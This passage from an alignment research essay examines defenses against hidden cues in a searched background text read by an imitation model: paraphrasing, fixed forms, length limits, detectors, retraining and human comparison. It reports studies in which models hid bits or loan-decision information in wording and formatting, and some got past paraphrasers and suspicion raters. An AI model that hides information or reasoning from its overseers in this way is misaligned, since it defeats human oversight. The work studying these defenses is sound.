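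log Prior(Z) + Σ average of log f(y | x, Z′), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

The average runs over many restatements of the same Z.

Suppose the writer preserves every claim and ignores the original wording. Then two versions of Z that make the same claims produce the same restatements with the same probabilities, so they fit the data equally well. In the husky example, calling the coat "dense" instead of "thick" gained 54 nats over a thousand husky photographs, because "dense" made f give weight to snow. With restatements, f may still respond to "dense" whenever the word appears, but it appears equally often whichever word the original used, so using "dense" in the original no longer gives that version an advantage in the search.

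A single paraphrase after the search is a weaker defense. It may reveal the cue, because f's probability for the right label drops from 0.95 to 0.90 when "dense" disappears, and it may remove the cue from the finished text. But the search chose the rest of the text while the cue was improving f's predictions, and the paraphrase would keep any false claim that survived as a result, such as the one about short tails. Developers would have to repeat the search to find the text that scores best without the cue.

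For the defense to work well, each round of scoring needs fresh restatements. If every candidate had one fixed restatement, the search would favor the candidate whose restatement happened to be worded in a way that scored well, and f would again receive a text selected for its wording.

Second, the average has to be over the logarithms of the probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose a cue is preserved in 60% of restatements and reversed in the other 40%, and f gives the right label a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The average probability is 0.58, higher than the 0.5 that f would give without a cue. But the average logarithm is 0.42 bits lower than without a cue, so averaging logarithms discourages unreliable cues.

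Third, people should judge the plausibility of the restatements too. Otherwise the search could find a vague sentence that people accept but that the paraphraser usually turns into a specific claim they would reject.

### When some of the wording survives

A real paraphraser keeps some of the original words. Suppose that for each choice between two synonyms, the paraphraser keeps the original word with probability s and otherwise picks either word at random. If s is 20%, the paraphrase contains the original word 60% of the time.

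The table applies this to three kinds of hidden content, using invented numbers. The first is a list of 40 coin-flip labels, each encoded in one word choice. The other two are cues that make f apply a rule it already knows. As in the earlier example, applying the rule gains 848 bits over 1,000 labels. One cue depends on a single word, and the other works only if ten words are all right. The gains are relative to a text that uses the other word in each place.

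| Word choices that survive | List of 40 labels, at most | One-word cue | Ten-word cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 bits | 848 bits | 848 bits |
| 80% | 21 bits | 678 bits | 296 bits |
| 50% | 7.5 bits | 424 bits | 48 bits |
| 20% | 1.2 bits | 170 bits | 5 bits |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paraphrasing quickly destroys lists and fragile cues. But the gain from a one-word cue falls only in proportion to s, so at 20% survival it is still 170 bits, and fixing one word adds at most one bit to the KL penalty, even if the penalty covers wording. Repetition also helps a cue survive. If all 40 word choices in a text lean the same way and f responds to the majority, a paraphrase at 20% survival still points in the right direction about 90% of the time. A person might see this lean as a slightly formal style.

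Even if a paraphraser removes most hidden cues, the search still favors cues that survive paraphrasing, provided that f responds to any such cues. Eliminating this pressure requires the cues' survival rate to be very close to zero.

### Measured effects

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made an early estimate of how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They hid random bits in a model's answers, had another model paraphrase the answers, and tried to recover the bits. In most tests, GPT-3.5 paraphrased text from the stronger GPT-4. Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte.

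At that rate, a page of 2,800 characters would retain about 8 bits, far below the 120 bits estimated for its wording. Eight bits are too few for a useful list of labels, but they are enough to select one of 256 rules that f can already apply.

The paraphrasing added about 5% to the price of generating the answers. It had little effect on the quality of answers to math questions. On open-ended instructions, it made a GPT-4 judge choose the answers over reference answers 8% less often.

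Developers later used paraphrasing to test for hidden content in the written scratchpads where reasoning models work through a problem before answering. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) reports that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet on paraphrased scratchpads did not lower its performance. The post treats this as some evidence that the original scratchpads did not encode hidden reasoning.

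Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing is reliable enough to support such conclusions. They trained a model to summarize loan applications and, in a separate pass, to accept or reject each application from its summary. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries did not state. Someone with only the financial facts could decide correctly about 70% of the time. The model learned to convey nationality through formatting, wording or claims, with two versions of each, and made the right decision every time.

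A light and an aggressive paraphraser then rewrote 1,000 summaries for each version. The model's accuracy on the rewritten summaries was as follows.

| Where the information was | Before | After light paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Claims | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the aggressive paraphraser largely removed the information in the wording. The light paraphraser kept 46% to 74% of the original two-word sequences, and the aggressive one kept roughly 17% to 30%. These shares don't directly measure how many synonym choices survive, but they suggest the middle rows of the first table are realistic.

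Anwar and colleagues planted the conventions by training on explicit examples, and they note that conventions that arise by themselves may be less sharply defined and so easier for paraphrasing to disrupt. However, each planted version relied on a single simple feature, which made it an easier target, and the light paraphraser still left most versions usable.

The results also show why the effect of a single paraphrase at the end of the search is hard to interpret. If performance doesn't fall, there may have been no hidden code, or the code may have survived. If it does fall, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the content. Paraphrasing throughout the search avoids part of this problem because developers don't have to decide whether a code was present, but they still need a paraphraser that changes the wording and preserves the claims.

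Rewording also had only a modest effect on the released Qwen autoencoder that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* audited. Replacing words in the explanations with synonyms preserved 83% of the reconstruction score, while shuffling the words preserved 37%. Some of the loss from synonyms must come from changes in meaning rather than a wording channel, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

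### What a paraphrase keeps, blurs and adds

A faithful paraphrase preserves a text's meaning, so it also preserves any hidden content carried by that meaning. A paraphraser applied to the sandbox explanations in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* might have changed the false "market" to "bazaar", but the claim would still have been false, and a reader trained on restatements would have learned to treat the two words alike.

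One version of paraphrasing does reduce this channel. Roger and Greenblatt also gave the paraphraser the question and told it to keep only the information relevant to answering it. A paraphraser that prepared Z this way for each photograph would drop the valley where the first breeders lived and keep the description of the coat. But it would then decide which claims matter, and the method was supposed to leave that judgment to people.

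Paraphrasing can also corrupt exact details. Anwar and colleagues used a model to compare summaries before and after rewriting, and it flagged degraded content in 3% of those from the light paraphraser and 16% of those from the aggressive one. The aggressive paraphraser changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000", labeled annual expenses as monthly, and turned 12 years into a decade and a half. On ordinary summaries with no hidden information, these changes led a second model to approve more loans that it should have rejected, and its accuracy on those applications fell from 67% to 59%.

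Developers could tell the paraphraser to copy numbers exactly, since a background text may be less useful without them, but this would also preserve any arbitrary digits. If people have no reason to prefer any value from 27.00 to 27.99 kilograms over the others, the two decimals can carry up to 6.6 bits of hidden information. Rounding every number to a precision that people can justify removes those digits and keeps "about 27 kilograms".

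Some choices are also hard for a paraphraser to change. Roger and Greenblatt point to the choice of an example to illustrate an abstract idea. A weaker model may be unable to think of another example that works as well, so it keeps the original and any information encoded in that choice. They suggest penalizing unusual examples when a standard one exists. This would make a background text less useful when its value lies in facts that people don't already know.

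The paraphraser was meant to be weaker than the writer so that it could not read a hidden message and pass it on. For Z, it should also be unrelated to f. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a private form and found that other GPT-4.1 readers recovered more from it than GPT-5 readers did. They suggest that models from one family may share tendencies, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. A related paraphraser might treat a cue as part of the meaning and preserve it. It might even add a cue, since Gisler and colleagues found that paraphrases by a model that favored dolphins passed on that preference.

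The search can also adapt to the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after the writing model was fixed, so they left out texts that exploit one paraphraser's mistakes. In the search for Z, the paraphraser is fixed first, and the search then tries millions of texts against it. *Despite Instructions* (2026) indicates that rewriting disrupts an established convention but that, if the reader can also learn, writer and reader can form a new one through the rewritten text. Developers can rotate several unrelated paraphrasers during the search and keep others back for a final test.

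A more ambitious approach is to train a paraphraser to expose hidden content instead of deleting it. Anwar and colleagues did this with a small model on a task of tracking coin flips. They trained it to rewrite text so that a reader who didn't know the private convention would benefit as much as one who did, and they penalized rewrites that changed the informed reader's answer. Both readers benefited almost equally from the rewritten text, because the paraphraser had put the hidden information into readable words.

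For a background text, this would be better than removal, because a rewrite that preserved the effect of "dense" in plain language would have to mention snow, and people could then reject it. But the training needs an uninformed reader, and f can't be that reader because its responses are in doubt. Developers could use people, at considerable expense, or a second imitation model built from a different base model.

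### Restricted forms

Developers can also standardize the wording instead of randomizing it. They could require one sentence per fact, a standard word for each idea, and alphabetical order. On the 120-bit page from earlier, setting the order and the sentence breaks by rule removes two thirds of the capacity. A program can enforce both rules exactly, so none of that capacity remains.

The vocabulary accounts for the rest and is harder to fix, because someone has to decide whether "dense" and "thick" express the same idea. Keeping both in the word list leaves the cue available, but merging them means Z can no longer express the difference between a coat with many hairs and one with long hairs, which might matter for some breeds. Fixed forms also suit lists of facts better than arguments, estimates with conditions, or anything else whose parts depend on each other.

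The choice of facts can also carry hidden content. If 40 true facts about huskies are equally useful and the page has room for 20, the selection alone can encode up to 37 bits, and a person checking each sentence would find nothing wrong. Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest who proposed small answer spaces met the same limit. The consistency requirements they added would not help here, because true facts are always consistent with each other.

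### Length limits

A length limit restricts both channels. Cutting the page from 20 facts to 10 lowers the capacity of its wording from 120 bits to about 51 and leaves fewer claims to choose among. A limit can also prevent copying of a whole text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept each explanation under 500 tokens and trained on longer passages, so the verbalizer could not score well by reproducing a whole passage, though it still quoted parts.

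But no useful limit would exclude a ten-bit cue, since ten bits is less than the information in three tokens of ordinary prose.

Under a tight length limit, the search can gain more from hiding information in its choice of words. Stating a rule takes a sentence that must displace another, while choosing between "dense" and "thick" can hint at the rule without taking extra space. Such a limit also conflicts with Christiano's aim of letting Z grow from a few pages to a library.

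### Detectors of unnatural text

Steiner proposes checking whether Z looks like human writing. This check blocks the gibberish that token-swapping searches tend to produce, and it is probably necessary for any search that can choose tokens freely.

Roger and Greenblatt tested a similar check by having GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious each answer looked. The ratings exposed blatant hidden messages. But when the writing system discarded answers that the rater would flag, an average of 2 bits of hidden information per answer still got past both the rater and the paraphraser. A search for background texts works the same way, dropping every text that the detector penalizes and keeping the best of the rest.

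The detector can't catch a cue made of ordinary words at ordinary frequencies, and Steiner expected that a stricter one would also block new knowledge. This detector is best used to exclude visibly strange text before people read it.

### Retraining the reader

The defenses so far change the text, but f can also be trained to ignore differences in wording. The search can exploit wording only because f responds to it in ways that people don't. Barnes's procedure already retrains f on fresh human judgments of the current Z, and restatements of Z provide more training data from the same judgments. If a person reads Z and labels a photograph, that label is also correct for every faithful restatement of Z, so one label can be used to train f on twenty different wordings.

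Retraining can also correct how f responds to a text's claims, which paraphrasing can't. If f treats a husky's exact weight as a sign of something unrelated, people who read two versions of the text with different weights will still give the same answers about most photographs, and f can learn to do the same. But someone has to think of varying the weight, and a long text contains many such details.

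*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* offers indirect evidence that learned conventions can fade quickly. Researchers taught language models to place hidden bits in their output, then trained them further on ordinary examples. The share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65% after about 1,500 examples, and to the 50% expected from guessing after 7,000.

This result is encouraging but an imperfect guide to f, because the retrained model wrote the text rather than reading it, and nothing rewarded the convention during the further training. In the search for Z, the score keeps rewarding any new mistake that helps, so retraining has to keep up with the search.

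### Comparing the reader with unaided people

The most direct check is to have people read the finished Z and answer questions the search never used, then compare their answers with f's. This check applies whether a difference comes from the wording, the claims or the formatting.

Suppose people get 70% of held-out questions from D right and f gets 75%. Because f can answer a very large number of questions, its accuracy is known almost exactly, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. With 660 human answers, the standard error is about 1.8 points, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. This agrees with the standard errors of 1 to 2 points that Anwar and colleagues report for samples of 1,000. Answers from one worker tend to be right or wrong together, so a small team would have to answer more questions. Detecting a 1-point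 gap would take 25 times as many answers, or about 16,500.

To account for f's greater knowledge of dogs, developers can instead compare how much Z improves f's accuracy with how much it improves people's. This requires people to answer both with and without Z. If people are 50% accurate without Z, detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between the two improvements takes about 1,450 answers in each condition, or 2,900 in total. Collecting them still costs little compared with training f.

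Using people for this comparison is important. In another loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model learned to convey the right decision through the tone of its summaries. An untrained model could use the tone just as well, so comparing the two showed no gap. People could presumably notice the tone too, but a cue that language models share and people miss would produce the same reassuring result. Anwar and colleagues suggest treating human comprehension as the fixed reference when the purpose is human oversight.

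Accuracy on D may not reveal the snow cue, because every husky in D stands on snow. But f is supposed to imitate people, so developers can also check whether f agrees with people on D*, where no correct answers are available. Shown a photograph of a husky on grass, people who follow the description will say "husky", but f may not if it is responding to the cue.

People sometimes disagree with each other, so the comparison needs their rate of disagreement as a baseline. If two people disagree on 10% of questions, and f disagrees with a person on 15%, then detecting the difference would take roughly 680 questions with two human answers each. People already label a sample of D* in the last step of Barnes's procedure, which would provide much of this data.

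The check is less likely to catch rare problems. If a cue changes f's answer on one question in 10,000, a sample of 680 has about a 7% chance of including any such question. The people also have to read Z without an assistant, which is practical if Z is a few pages long but impossible if it is the size of a library.

### Combining the defenses

No single defense covers every way that hidden content can affect predictions. For a short Z, it would be sensible to score it on restatements from several unrelated paraphrasers, fix the order and rounding, retrain f as the search proceeds, and then compare f with unaided people on D*. Developers would also have to keep the correct answers in D out of f's training, because if f were trained for accuracy, it could learn a code from whatever survives paraphrasing.

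| Route | Most useful defenses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| f misreads the wording | Restatements during the search, fixed forms, retraining | Cues that survive all the paraphrasers |
| f misreads certain claims | Retraining, comparison with people | Effects on rare questions |
| f learns a code from the correct answers | Keeping those answers out of f's training, testing an independent reader | Codes that the independent reader shares |
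| Assistants respond to the wording | Giving assistants restatements, labeling some questions without them | Passages and questions that people can't handle alone |
| People and f both accept a false claim | None of these | The false claim |

The last row is not strictly hidden content, because people and f interpret the text the same way. But none of these defenses would catch such a claim, because it survives paraphrase, fits any standard form, looks natural and produces no gap between f and people. If it also predicts D well, only the human prior can rule it out.

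Comparing f with unaided people is the most informative check, and the first to fail when Z is as large as a library. Developers can still make the comparison on short passages, but not on predictions that depend on many passages at once. For those predictions, they have to rely on assistants, whose own responses to the wording are part of what they need to test.
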